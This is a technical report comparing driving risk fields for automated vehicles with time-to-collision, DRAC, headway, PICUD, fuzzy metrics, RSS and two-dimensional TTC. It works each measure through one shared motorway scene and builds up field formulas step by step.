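# Driving potential fields as a measure of collision risk for autonomous vehicles, compared with time-to-collision and other risk measures

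## What a risk field is and what it is used for

A driving potential field, or risk field, is a function that assigns every position on the road around a vehicle a number for how dangerous it would be to be there. The number is high close to other vehicles and road edges and falls with distance, so a plot of it looks like a relief map with a hill over each hazard. Engineers borrowed the idea from robotics, where imaginary forces push a robot away from obstacles, and since about 2015 they have increasingly used it to measure risk on the road. The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose risk is being measured, which in simulation work is usually the automated vehicle under test (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). A surrounding vehicle is any other vehicle near enough to affect that risk.

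An automated vehicle needs such a number because it has to act before anything has gone wrong, and crash records are little help with that. *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on highways* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) cites a figure of about 1.25 million road deaths a year. Yet a single study often has too few crashes to support a statistically significant conclusion, and nobody can use crash records to assess a new braking system before it has been on the road. Traffic researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures, numbers computed from vehicle motion that stand in for crash risk. The situations they measure occur far more often than crashes, can be observed in ordinary traffic, and ought to reflect how crashes come about. The best-known measure is time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present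 speed and course.

Most of these measures describe one pair of vehicles at one instant. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that this leaves out where the danger lies around the car and how several vehicles together shape it. They define a risk field as a non-negative number at each point of the road plane at each moment. Such a field has a value everywhere, even when time-to-collision has none, such as when the leader is pulling away, and a single map can hold any number of vehicles. A field whose values were unrelated to crashes would also have these advantages, so they do not show that a field measures collision risk.

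In safety engineering, risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic field approach for motorway driving risk assessment*, build their field from these two factors, with crash energy as the severity. Under this definition, a less likely crash can be the greater risk. For example, a crash at a closing speed of 20 m/s is a hundred times as severe as a bump at 2 m/s, because the energy grows with the square of the closing speed. If the chance of the crash is 0.1% and the chance of the bump is 2%, the crash is a twentieth as likely but carries five times the risk.

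Many published fields are looser than this. Some leave out severity, and some represent a driver's unease at having another car close by. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) describes potential fields as more physically interpretable than surrogate measures, but that is true mainly of their vocabulary. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the magnitudes usually depend on hand-chosen coefficients and thresholds, and that driving risk has no objective ground truth of the kind that depth or object location has. Because no instrument can measure risk the way a laser measures distance, a field has to be tested indirectly, for example by checking whether it is high before crashes or before drivers brake and swerve.

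### Heights, slopes and forces

A potential is a single number at each point of space, and height above sea level is the easiest one to picture. The gradient of the potential points in the direction in which the height rises fastest, and its length is the steepness. A ball on the surface feels a push the opposite way, downhill. Writing U for the potential and F for the force,

F = −∇U.

For a robot that has to reach a goal without hitting anything, the designer makes up the landscape. The goal lies at the bottom of a wide basin, which supplies attraction, and each obstacle is a hill, which supplies repulsion. The whole potential is the sum

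U(x) = U_att(x) + U_rep,1(x) + U_rep,2(x) + …

Adding separate sources together in this way is called superposition. Heights add as numbers, while the forces derived from them add as vectors, so forces in opposite directions can cancel.

In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, Khatib (1986) specified that the repulsive potential around an obstacle should never be negative, should have no breaks or kinks, and should rise to infinity at the obstacle's surface. It should also be zero beyond a chosen distance, so that far-off obstacles do not affect the robot's motion. He based that distance on the robot's speed and its ability to slow down, which matter much more for a car.

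A small example shows the method working and failing. A robot travels in a straight line between two posts, each 3 m from its path, towards a goal 10 m beyond them. The goal pulls the robot with a constant force of 1.6 units, and each post pushes it away with a force of 25 divided by the square of its distance from the robot in metres. These constants were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The robot moves in the direction of the total force, slowly enough that momentum can be ignored.

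| Distance before the gap | Pull forward | Push back from both posts | Net force forward | Height of the potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 1.60 | 0.64 | +0.96 | 34.7 |
| 4 m | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 | 32.4 |
| 2 m | 1.60 | 2.13 | −0.53 | 33.1 |
| 0 m (between the posts) | 1.60 | 0 | +1.60 | 32.7 |

Starting 8 m from a gap 6 m wide between two posts, the robot moves toward lower potential until it is 4 m from the gap. There, each post is 5 m away and pushes the robot with a force of 1, of which 0.8 points backward and 0.6 sideways. The sideways parts cancel, and the backward parts add up to 1.6, which equals the pull of the goal, so the robot stops and stays there. It is in a local minimum, a point where the potential rises in every direction even though it is lower further on. A single post directly ahead would also stop the robot, but the slightest sideways nudge would then send it around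 the post, whereas here the two posts push it back to the middle.

Khatib acknowledged the problem of local minima and proposed that a higher-level planner supply intermediate goals. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* avoids local minima by using harmonic functions. The value of a harmonic function at any point equals its average over a circle around that point, so it cannot have a local minimum in open space. The method as presented needs a known environment, and a motorway does not meet that requirement.

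Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, reported a more serious problem than traps. When they ran a potential-field controller on a 125 kg robot with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, the robot could start to swing from side to side. In a narrow corridor, a small protrusion in one wall set off oscillations that ended in a collision. They explained the oscillations with a stability analysis, in which the condition for smooth motion becomes harder to meet as speed, steering lag and the delay between sensor readings increase. They gave up potential fields as a result. A car at motorway speed moves about thirty times as fast as their robot, so the same problem is a concern for steering a car directly by such forces, though it doesn't affect whether the height of the field is a good measure of danger.

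### From drivers to robots and back to the road

The idea that a driver moves through a field is older than mobile robots. The psychologists Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, described a "field of safe travel" in front of every car. Shavit (2026), in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*, quotes their definition, "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded", and their insistence that the field exists whether or not the driver is aware of it. Obstacles and the car's limited ability to turn at speed both reduce the field. It is roughly the opposite of a risk field, since it marks where the car can go.

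Gibson and Crooks defined one number for their field, the field-zone ratio, which is the depth of the field ahead divided by the shortest distance in which the car can stop. With 60 m of clear road and a stopping distance of 40 m, the ratio is 1.5. As it falls towards 1, the driver begins to feel in danger. Gibson and Crooks concluded in a footnote that better brakes alone make nobody safer, because drivers soon learn the shorter stopping distance and keep the same ratio as before.

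Apart from that ratio, the theory was qualitative. In *The Field of Safe Motion*, a paper on the website of the robotaxi company Waymo, Johnson, Engström and Victor describe it as still conceptual almost 90 years later. Their computable version checks whether a driver has a collision-free way out at each moment, given what the car can physically do and what other road users might foreseeably do. Earlier, in *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink placed obstacles at 77 positions in a driving simulator to map how much risk drivers perceived at each.

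Khatib began using fields in his work on controlling robot arms. At that time, planning software handled collision avoidance by working out a safe path and sending it to the motors, but planning was generally several orders of magnitude slower than the robot's own responses. An artificial field was quick enough to compute inside the control loop. His implementation updated the motor commands 225 times a second, and he demonstrated an industrial arm avoiding moving obstacles that it tracked with a camera.

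Robotics researchers adopted the method for path planning over the following decade, and vehicle researchers followed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Driving safety field theory modeling and its application in pre-collision warning system*, describe some of this work, including a 2006 scheme by Rossetter and Gerdes that used an artificial potential to keep a car in its lane. Their own driving safety field, which began with papers in 2014 and 2015, has a different purpose. It adds up the danger from stationary objects and lane markings, from moving vehicles, and from the traits of their drivers, and the 2016 paper uses the total to warn of collisions. The field has no attraction because it has no goal.

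Most of the models in the following sections build on that change of purpose or were designed in reaction to it. In 2020, Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues replaced the formulas borrowed from physics with an explicit collision probability. The newest work moves away from fixed formulas altogether. *DRIFT* models risk with an equation like the one for smoke in moving air. Risk drifts, spreads and decays over time, and some of it can build up in the space hidden behind a truck. Tian and colleagues train a neural network only on pairs of positions, labeled to show which is riskier but not by how much.

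### Steering, scoring and rewarding

Papers use risk fields to steer the car, to score how dangerous a situation is, and to reward a learning agent, often without distinguishing between these uses. A field can be good for one use and poor for another.

Steering uses the slope of the risk field. In a racing simulator, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2016, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Safety Based Control for Autonomous Driving*) split the repulsive force from nearby cars into a sideways part, which becomes a steering command, and a lengthwise part, which becomes a command to speed up or brake. They then average these commands with those of a learned driving policy and a path-tracking rule, giving the field a weight of 0.3. Adding 100 to the field's value at every point would not change how the car drives. Their force also depends only on distance, so a car that is braking hard produces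 the same force as one holding its speed at the same spot. That may be adequate for steering on a simulated track, but it is plainly inadequate as a measure of risk.

Scoring uses the height of the field, which must mean the same thing in every scene for a warning threshold to work. Zuo, Bian and colleagues (2025) use their field this way in *Composite Safety Potential Field for Highway Driving Risk Assessment*, to identify moments in recorded traffic when drivers reacted to closeness or an impending collision. Forces are unsuitable for scoring because, as Wang, Wu and colleagues explain, forces from opposite sides cancel while the dangers behind them do not. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues raised the same objection in 2017 to the force used in earlier safety-field work. For example, when the robot is exactly in the gap between the posts, the two repulsive forces cancel completely, but the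 repulsive part of the height is 16.7, the highest value anywhere on its path.

A risk field can supply part of the numerical reward in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to drive by trial and error. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, lists collision penalties among the most common rewards. These penalties are sparse because they apply only after the car has hit something, and some researchers add running penalties for a short time-to-collision or a short headway. A risk field can also serve as a running penalty, with a signal at every step. Its scale matters less here than in scoring, because the designer can tune the penalty's weight. But the agent learns to maximise its total reward over a whole drive, so a flaw in the field that would cause an occasional false alarm in a warning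 system can, for example, teach the agent never to overtake.

The rest of this report focuses on using risk fields for scoring and rewarding. Successful steering is weak evidence that a field suits either use, because a car can avoid every obstacle in a simulator even when the field's values are unrelated to crash risk.

### A traffic scene for comparison

Later sections compute their measures on one and the same scene, on a straight motorway.

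| Vehicle | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego car | – | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| Lead car | Same lane, 20 m ahead, bumper to bumper | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Third car | Next lane, level with the ego car, 1.5 m away side to side | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |

The ego car is closing on the lead car at 5 m/s and must react within a few seconds to avoid hitting it. The third car's risk is harder to score. It is much nearer than the lead car but has no speed relative to the ego car. A measure based on closing speed therefore gives it no weight, while one based on distance may rank it above the lead car. The third car also occupies the space the ego car would swerve into if the lead car braked.

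## How time-to-collision and the other established measures work

Each established measure is a single number calculated from the positions and speeds of two vehicles and an assumption about how they will move next. That assumption matters more than the formula. In the motorway scene, the ego car's position is acceptable under measures that assume the lead car will hold its speed, but dangerous under most of those that assume it may brake hard.

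### If both cars keep their speed

Time-to-collision (TTC) dates from the early 1970s. It is the bumper-to-bumper gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap / (v_ego − v_lead)

If the ego car is no faster than the car ahead, the two never meet and TTC is infinite. For the lead car, the formula gives 20 / 5 = 4 s. *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) puts the commonly used threshold at 1.5 to 3 s, so the lead car would not trigger a warning. TTC is undefined for the third car because it is alongside.

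The same 4 s can describe very different situations. A car closing at 20 m/s on a vehicle 80 m ahead also has a TTC of 4 s, but it has to brake four times as hard as the ego car, and a crash at that closing speed would release sixteen times the energy. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) accounts for the braking, though not for the energy. A car that brakes at a constant rate b closes a further (v_ego − v_lead)² / 2b before the speeds match. Setting that distance equal to the gap gives

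DRAC = (v_ego − v_lead)² / (2 × gap)

This is 0.625 m/s² for the lead car, which is gentle braking, and 2.5 m/s² for the faster approach.

Some papers leave the 2 out of the DRAC formula, including Lu and colleagues' paper and *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023). Their version gives 1.25 m/s² for the lead car, which is twice the braking needed. At that rate the ego car would match speeds after 4 s with 10 m to spare. Anyone who borrows a DRAC threshold should check which formula it was set for.

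DRAC also means little unless it is compared with the available braking, as de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023) point out in *PRISMA*. The brake threat number is DRAC divided by the available deceleration, and at 1 or more the car can no longer avoid the crash by braking. With 6.8 m/s² available, the lead car's ratio is 0.09. On ice, with perhaps 1 m/s² available, it is 0.63. Both figures assume immediate braking. After a one-second delay, the gap is 15 m and DRAC has risen to 0.83 m/s².

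TTC and DRAC describe a single instant. To score a whole encounter, analysts often take the lowest TTC, but that ignores how long the danger lasted. Time-exposed TTC is the total time spent below a threshold. Time-integrated TTC is the area between the threshold and the TTC curve, so it also counts how far below the threshold the value fell. Suppose the threshold is 3 s, and one driver follows at a TTC of 2.8 s for five seconds while another drops to 1 s for two seconds. The first driver has the higher time-exposed TTC, 5 s against 2 s. The second has the higher time-integrated TTC, 4 s² against 1 s², which is surely the better ranking. Both measures are zero if TTC was infinite throughout the encounter, so neither helps in that case.

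### If the leader brakes

The best-known weakness of TTC is that it misses the danger of following closely at the same speed. Suppose two cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 5 m. They are not closing, so TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero, yet the follower has only a sixth of a second to respond if the leader brakes. A variant called modified TTC includes acceleration and drops to 1.6 s when the leader brakes at 4 m/s², but by then the danger has already begun. Lu and colleagues also note that acceleration estimates are noisy, which is a practical reason to leave acceleration out.

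Time headway is the simplest remedy:

headway = gap / v_ego

Headway is 0.17 s for the tailgating pair and 0.8 s for the ego car behind the lead car. Regulators in several countries base recommendations and fines on it, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021). Two seconds is a common threshold. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal, for example, treat anything longer as free-flowing traffic. But headway doesn't account for the lead car's speed. If the lead car were standing still 20 m ahead, headway would still be 0.8 s, while DRAC would be 15.6 m/s², more than an ordinary car's brakes can deliver.

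PICUD, the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration, is the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a stop at the same rate α, with the follower starting after a reaction time t:

PICUD = (v_lead² − v_ego²) / 2α + gap − v_ego × t

A negative PICUD means a crash, so the threshold is zero. With the braking rate of 3.3 m/s² and reaction time of 1 s that Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues used in 2017, the ego car's PICUD is −39 m. At 6.8 m/s² it is −22 m. Both values indicate a crash, but their size depends heavily on the assumed braking rate.

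The braking rate makes no difference for the tailgating pair, because their speeds are equal and the braking terms cancel, leaving 5 − 30 = −25 m. In steady following, PICUD is negative whenever the headway is shorter than the reaction time. It therefore detects the risk of tailgating at equal speeds, which TTC misses, but it also flags every driver who follows at less than a second, including those who do so every day without incident. De Gelder and colleagues consider the assumption of maximum braking suitable for emergencies but less suitable for ordinary driving, where drivers brake in many different ways.

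The two fuzzy measures replace the sharp threshold with a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). The Proactive Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (PFS) assumes that the leader brakes as hard as it can. It uses two distances, both from the formula

d = v_ego × t + v_ego² / 2b − v_lead² / 2b_max

Here b is a comfortable braking rate for the ego car when calculating the safe distance, and its maximum braking rate when calculating the unsafe distance. The score is 0 beyond the safe distance, 1 within the unsafe distance, and changes linearly between them. Lu and colleagues set the reaction time at 1 s, comfortable braking at 1 m/s² and maximum braking at 6.8 m/s². This gives the ego car an unsafe distance of 42 m and a safe distance of 308 m, so it scores 1 with a gap of 20 m. A safe distance of 308 m is unrealistic on a busy motorway, and is almost entirely due to the very low value for comfortable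 braking.

The Critical Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (CFS) uses the same scoring but assumes that the leader holds its speed. The ego car keeps its current acceleration during the reaction time and then brakes. If its speed is constant, it closes 5 m during the reaction time and another 1.8 m under hard braking or 12.5 m under comfortable braking. The two distances are therefore 6.8 m and 17.5 m, both shorter than the 20 m gap, so the score is 0. If the ego car were accelerating at 1 m/s², the score would be 0.23. CFS is therefore closer to TTC than to PFS, and like TTC it misses the risk of tailgating.

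Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, turns the hard-braking case into a rule for automated vehicles. The follower must keep a distance of

d_RSS = v_ego × t + ½at² + (v_ego + at)² / 2b_ego − v_lead² / 2b_lead

Here a is the most the ego car might accelerate during its reaction time, b_ego is the braking it must be capable of afterwards, and b_lead is the hardest braking expected of the leader. If a is zero, this is the PFS formula. With a reaction time of 1 s, a leader that brakes at 6.8 m/s² and an ego car that can brake at 4 m/s², the required distance is 74 m, or 88 m if the ego car might first accelerate at 2 m/s².

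RSS also has a minimum sideways distance, and it counts a situation as dangerous only when both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short. This makes it one of the few established measures that can assess the third car. That car is level with the ego car, so the lengthwise distance is already too short, and the situation is dangerous if 1.5 m is too short sideways. But RSS only classifies situations as dangerous or not, so it cannot rank two dangerous ones. Westhofen and colleagues add that RSS overlooks some cases on slopes and changing road surfaces and does not account for perception errors.

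| Measure | Assumed behaviour of the leader | Ego car behind the lead car | Two cars at 30 m/s, 5 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Holds its speed | 4 s | Infinite |
| DRAC | Holds its speed | 0.625 m/s² | 0 |
| CFS | Holds its speed | 0 (safe) | 0 (safe) |
| Headway | None | 0.8 s | 0.17 s |
| PICUD, braking at 3.3 m/s² | Brakes to a stop | −39 m | −25 m |
| PFS | Brakes as hard as it can | 1 (unsafe) | 1 (unsafe) |
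| RSS, ego car braking at 4 m/s² | Brakes as hard as it can | Needs 74 m, has 20 m | Needs 76 m, has 5 m |

Both assumptions about the leader are valid. TTC and DRAC show whether the driver has to act now, while the hard-braking measures show whether the driver could still avoid a collision if the leader braked hard. A risk field that is high behind every closely followed car may therefore differ from TTC and still be an equally good measure of danger.

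### Paths that cross

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one vehicle leaving the area where two paths cross and the other vehicle entering it. If a car enters that area 1.2 s after a truck leaves it, PET is 1.2 s. Smaller values mean a nearer miss. Analysts measure PET after the event, so it needs no assumption about the future. It suits junctions, where the crossing area is obvious, but it doesn't account for how fast the vehicles were going or how hard they braked. None of the paths in the motorway scene cross, so PET is undefined there.

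A live system has to predict PET. For lane changes, Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues draw a line across the road where the changing vehicle crosses the lane marking, and predict when each vehicle will reach it, assuming constant speed. The same calculation for the ego car and the lead car shows how PET relates to headway and TTC. At a line level with the lead car's rear bumper, the time between the two cars is the headway, 0.8 s. At a line 40 m further on, it is 0.4 s. At 80 m it is zero, and both cars reach that line after 4 s, which is the TTC. Beyond that line, predicted PET is negative, which is a problem when adding up the risks from several vehicles, because a negative value would cancel a real danger from another vehicle.

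### Two-dimensional time-to-collision

Ordinary TTC only covers movement along the lane. If the third car starts to drift towards the ego car at 0.5 m/s, it will touch the ego car's side in 3 s, sooner than the ego car would reach the lead car, but ordinary TTC is still undefined for it.

Two-dimensional TTC handles this case. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, set out a version that Guo and colleagues published in 2023. It treats each car as a rectangle and works as follows:

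1. Divide the lengthwise gap by the lengthwise closing speed. This gives the time at which the front of one car would draw level with the rear of the other.
2. Work out how far apart the two centre lines will be at that time. If the distance is less than a car's width, the cars overlap sideways and will collide. If not, one car passes the other, and the lengthwise time is infinite.
3. Do the same sideways. Divide the sideways gap by the sideways closing speed, then check whether the cars will overlap lengthwise at that time.
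4. Take the smaller of the two times.

A cut-in shows why both checks are necessary. Suppose the car 20 m ahead at 20 m/s is in the next lane instead, with a sideways gap of 1.5 m between the two cars, and moves into the ego car's lane at a constant sideways speed. Both cars are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide.

| Sideways speed | When the ego car draws level with its rear (4 s) | When the sideways gap closes | Two-dimensional TTC |
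|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | Centre lines 1.3 m apart, overlap | 3.0 s, ego car still 5 m behind | 4.0 s, rear-end crash |
| 0.35 m/s | Centre lines 1.9 m apart, no overlap | 4.3 s, ego car's front 1.4 m past its rear | 4.3 s, sideswipe |
| 0.2 m/s | Centre lines 2.5 m apart, no overlap | 7.5 s, ego car already past | Infinite |

A program should compare absolute distances in steps 2 and 3. In the last row, the ego car's front will be 13 m beyond the other car's front when the sideways gap closes. If the program kept the sign, it would treat −13 m as less than a car's length and report a crash that cannot happen.

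The example also shows that TTC can still jump abruptly when the second dimension is included. Two-dimensional TTC is 5.8 s at a sideways speed of 0.26 m/s and infinite at 0.25 m/s, so a sensor error of one centimetre per second could switch it between the two. Westhofen and colleagues describe the same kind of jump in a related measure, the last moment at which braking still helps, where a small change in the other vehicle's heading can remove the predicted collision. A risk field that varies smoothly with position and speed has the advantage of avoiding such jumps.

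Guo and colleagues assume that both vehicles point the same way, which is reasonable for a slow lane change on a motorway but not for a roundabout. A car angled at 10° to the road takes up about 2.6 m of its width instead of 1.8 m. Behera and colleagues correct for this by projecting the other vehicle's length and width onto the ego car's axes and rotating its velocity to match. They also extend the method to trucks with trailers, and in simulated cut-ins their measure detected 14 of 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 for the earlier formulation.

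The error from using the simpler formula depends on the situation. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary TTC with a three-dimensional version in simulation. The ordinary values could be off by 300% when TTC was above 1.5 s, and by about 20% when it was lower. A 20% error matters less for a last-second warning than for a study that uses a fixed threshold to count conflicts.

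Danger from the side is also the usual reason given for using risk fields. But if a study compares a field only with ordinary TTC, the field will get credit for detecting sideswipes and cut-ins that two-dimensional TTC would also have detected. Two-dimensional TTC still has no finite value for a car that stays alongside at a constant distance, like the third car in the motorway scene.

### Where time-to-collision stands now

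The ordinary time-to-collision formula takes one subtraction and one division. The result is in seconds, which an engineer can compare directly with a reaction time, and the only parameter is the threshold. PICUD needs two assumed values to produce a result, and RSS needs four. Choosing the time-to-collision threshold still takes judgement, and Westhofen and colleagues note that a suitable limit for a human driver may not suit an automated one.

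These qualities have kept TTC in use. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, scores planned trajectories on whether they keep an acceptable TTC, avoid collisions and stay on the road, and on comfort and progress. *CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its driving model on NAVSIM and also uses the score as a training reward. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) computes the minimum TTC and the headway for simulated scenarios written by language models, as part of labelling each outcome safe, inefficient or unsafe. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, uses the same constant-speed TTC in its crash-avoidance test protocol.

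Planners use it as a cost. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, compute a two-dimensional TTC to every surrounding vehicle and take the shortest. Instead of checking rectangles for overlap, they draw an enlarged ellipse around the region where the two vehicles would touch, and solve a quadratic equation for the moment of entry. The cost is

J = (1 − min(TTC / 5 s, 1))²

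so it is zero at 5 s or more and rises to 1 at contact. With cars 4.5 m long, the larger ellipse shortens the ego car's TTC to the lead car from 4 s to 3.6 s, for a cost of 0.08. The third car lies outside the ellipse and costs nothing. Mo and colleagues don't rely on this cost alone, and a separate supervisor checks the planned path for collisions and can override it.

Regulation uses headway as well as TTC. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways. The text that Lexploria reproduces sets the minimum following distance at the car's speed multiplied by a time gap. If another vehicle cuts in, the car may temporarily follow more closely, but the system must restore the distance without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. The regulation also describes two driver models for judging which crashes a competent and careful human could have prevented. One reacts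 to thresholds, including ones for headway and TTC. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, was developed from the work on PFS and CFS. The rules are still changing, and GlobalAutoRegs (2025) records an amendment that the responsible UN forum adopted in June 2025 with no votes against.

Westhofen and colleagues tried out a selection procedure on 43 measures to find ones that suit an automated car turning left across oncoming traffic. They rejected TTC because simple motion models often predict no collision at a junction, so TTC is infinite for much of the manoeuvre. They also rejected potential fields, because they could not establish with enough certainty that the values were valid. PET, the required acceleration and several collision probabilities passed. The selection relied on their own expert judgement about one kind of junction, and they say they found no suitable evidence for many of the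 measures.

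## Building the repulsive field of a surrounding vehicle

Most published repulsive fields correct a fault in an earlier one, so this section starts with the simplest and adds one feature at a time. The calculations below use the motorway scene and measure distance between the centres of the cars. With cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the lead car's centre is 24.5 m ahead of the ego car's, and the third car's is 3.3 m to the side.

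### Distance alone

The simplest field depends only on the distance d from the source. An inverse power, A/dⁿ, rises to infinity at the source. An exponential, A·e^(−d/s), and a Gaussian, A·e^(−d²/2σ²), peak at a finite height A, and s or σ sets how quickly they decrease with distance. The Gaussian is flat at the top and steepest at d = σ, so a steering force derived from it weakens as the cars start to overlap. This is not a problem when the field is used only to score risk.

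Designers also combine these shapes, as in the Yukawa potential, A·e^(−αd)/d, which comes from nuclear physics. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the common choices for static obstacles.

| Field (A = 1) | Lead car at 20 m/s | Lead car at 30 m/s | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/d | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.30 |
| Exponential, s = 10 m | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.72 |
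| Gaussian, σ = 10 m | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.95 |

All three functions give the lead car the same value whether the ego car is closing on it or falling behind at 5 m/s. They also give the third car a value 7 to 19 times as high as the lead car's, because they don't account for direction. A distance of 3.3 m between centres leaves a small gap when two cars are side by side, but means they have collided when one is directly ahead of the other.

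### Separate scales along and across the lane

The usual repair is to measure distance along the lane (Δx) and across it (Δy) on different scales:

U = exp(−½[(Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)²])

Lines of equal risk are now ellipses instead of circles. In *A Driving Risk Surrogate and Its Application in Car-Following Scenario at Expressway*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) suggest that being 30 m behind a car is about as risky as being 2 m to its side, which would make σx fifteen times σy.

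With σx = 20 m and σy = 2 m, the lead car scores 0.47 and the third car 0.26. Increasing σy to 3 m raises the third car's score to 0.55, above the lead car's. The ranking therefore depends on a constant that the designer picked by hand, and the formula does not show which ranking is right.

If the lead car speeds up to 30 m/s, its score stays at 0.47, but TTC rises from 4 s to infinity, and PICUD, the gap left after both cars brake to a stop, rises from −39 m to +37 m. A speed term therefore has to raise the lead car's score when the gap is closing and lower it when the gap is opening, without a jump as the closing speed passes through zero. It should leave the third car's score unchanged, since that car has no speed relative to the ego car.

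### Adding the closing speed

One way to do this is to lengthen the field along the lane as the closing speed c increases, for example with σx = 20 m × e^(c/10), where c is in m/s. The lead car then scores 0.76 when the ego car is closing at 5 m/s and 0.13 when the lead car is pulling away at 5 m/s. The third car stays at 0.26 because its Δx is zero. σy would need a similar term to account for sideways drift.

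Tan, Wang and Zhong (2023), in *RCP-RF*, use this kind of stretch. They complain that earlier fields depend only on the motion of the surrounding vehicle, as if the ego car's own motion had no effect on its risk. For a source with length L and width W that holds its speed, their field is 1 divided by a virtual distance:

virtual distance = √[(Δx / kL)² + (Δy / W)²]

When the cars are approaching each other, k = 1 + log₂(1 + v_rel), where v_rel is the relative speed in m/s. When they are separating, k = (1 + e^(−v_rel/v_ego)) × W/L. The lead car's field at the ego car is 0.66 when the two are approaching and 0.13 when they are separating. The third car's field there is 0.55. These figures leave out the published algorithm's range cutoff and its averaging over randomly drawn accelerations.

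The order is sensible, but the two formulas for k give different values at zero closing speed. For cars of this size, k is 1 when they are approaching very slowly and 0.8 when they are separating very slowly, so the field of a car straight ahead drops by a fifth when the gap stops closing and starts to widen. A car following at a steady distance constantly switches between the two.

A multiplying factor can have the same effect as a stretch. Wang, Wang and colleagues' survey includes the form e^(−α₁d) / (1 + e^(−α₂vd)) for moving cars. If v is the closing speed and α₂ is 0.01, the denominator multiplies the lead car's field by 0.77 when the car is closing and by 0.23 when it is leaving. For the third car, the factor is 0.5. The factor changes smoothly as the closing speed passes through zero.

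### The driving safety field

Wang, Wu and colleagues account for speed differently. Their driving safety field has three parts:

E_S = E_R + E_V + E_D

The potential field E_R comes from things that stand still, the kinetic field E_V from things that move, and the behaviour field E_D from the drivers of the moving vehicles. Each is a field strength, an arrow pointing away from the source, so it corresponds to the slope of a risk map and not to its height. The lengths of the arrows are:

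- Stationary object: E_R = K·R·M / r^k₁
- Lane marking: E_R = LT·R·(D/2 − r)^k₂
- Moving object: E_V = K·R·M·k₃ / [(k₃ − v cos θ)·r^k₁]
- Driver of a moving vehicle: E_D = DR·E_V

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Distance from the source |
| K | Constant that sets the overall scale |
| k₁, k₂ | Constants that set how sharply the field changes with distance (k₁ > 1, k₂ > 0) |
| M | Virtual mass of the source |
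| R | Road conditions at the source: visibility, grip, curvature and slope |
| v, θ | Speed of the source, and the angle between its direction of travel and the line to the point |
| k₃ | Speed of an imaginary wave, 45 m/s in the road tests |
| LT | Type of lane marking, higher for a solid line than a dashed one |
| D | Lane width |
| DR | Driver risk factor from 0 to 1, a weighted sum of scores for physical and mental state, cognition, skill and traffic violations |

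The kinetic field is modelled on the Doppler effect, which makes a siren sound higher in front of an ambulance than behind it. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, the factor k₃/(k₃ − v cos θ) is 1.8 straight ahead, 1 to the side and 0.69 behind. The constant k₃ corresponds to the wave speed and is 45 m/s here. If the car reaches that speed (162 km/h), as some do on German motorways, the field straight ahead becomes infinite, and at higher speeds it turns negative.

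Virtual mass combines the object's mass m, a factor T for its type, and its speed v in km/h:

M = m·T·(1.566 × 10⁻¹⁴ × v^6.687 + 0.3345)

The part in brackets is a curve that Wang, Wu and colleagues fitted to the average number of deaths per accident on five classes of Chinese road in 2013. The average was 0.31 on the slowest class, with a typical speed of 30 km/h, and 0.67 on the fastest, at 100 km/h. Five points are few for fitting three constants, and the classes of road surely differ in more than speed. There are no data above 100 km/h, where the curve climbs steeply. At 130 km/h, a normal speed on many European motorways, it gives 2.5 deaths per accident.

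To get from field strength to a risk score, the model first calculates the force on the ego car, which is the field strength multiplied by the ego car's own virtual mass, road factor and (1 + DR). The safety potential energy, SPE, is the work needed to bring the ego car from far away to its present position against that force. It plays the role of height. Writing the ego car's quantities with the subscript e, and C for K·R·R_e·M·M_e·(1 + DR_e), the energies are:

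- Stationary object: SPE = C / [(k₁ − 1)·r^(k₁−1)]
- Moving object: SPE = C·k₃ / [(k₁ − 1)·r^(k₁−1)] × [(k₃ − v cos θ)^(1−k₁) / (k₃ − v)]^(1/k₁)
- Driver of a moving vehicle: DR times the energy for the moving object
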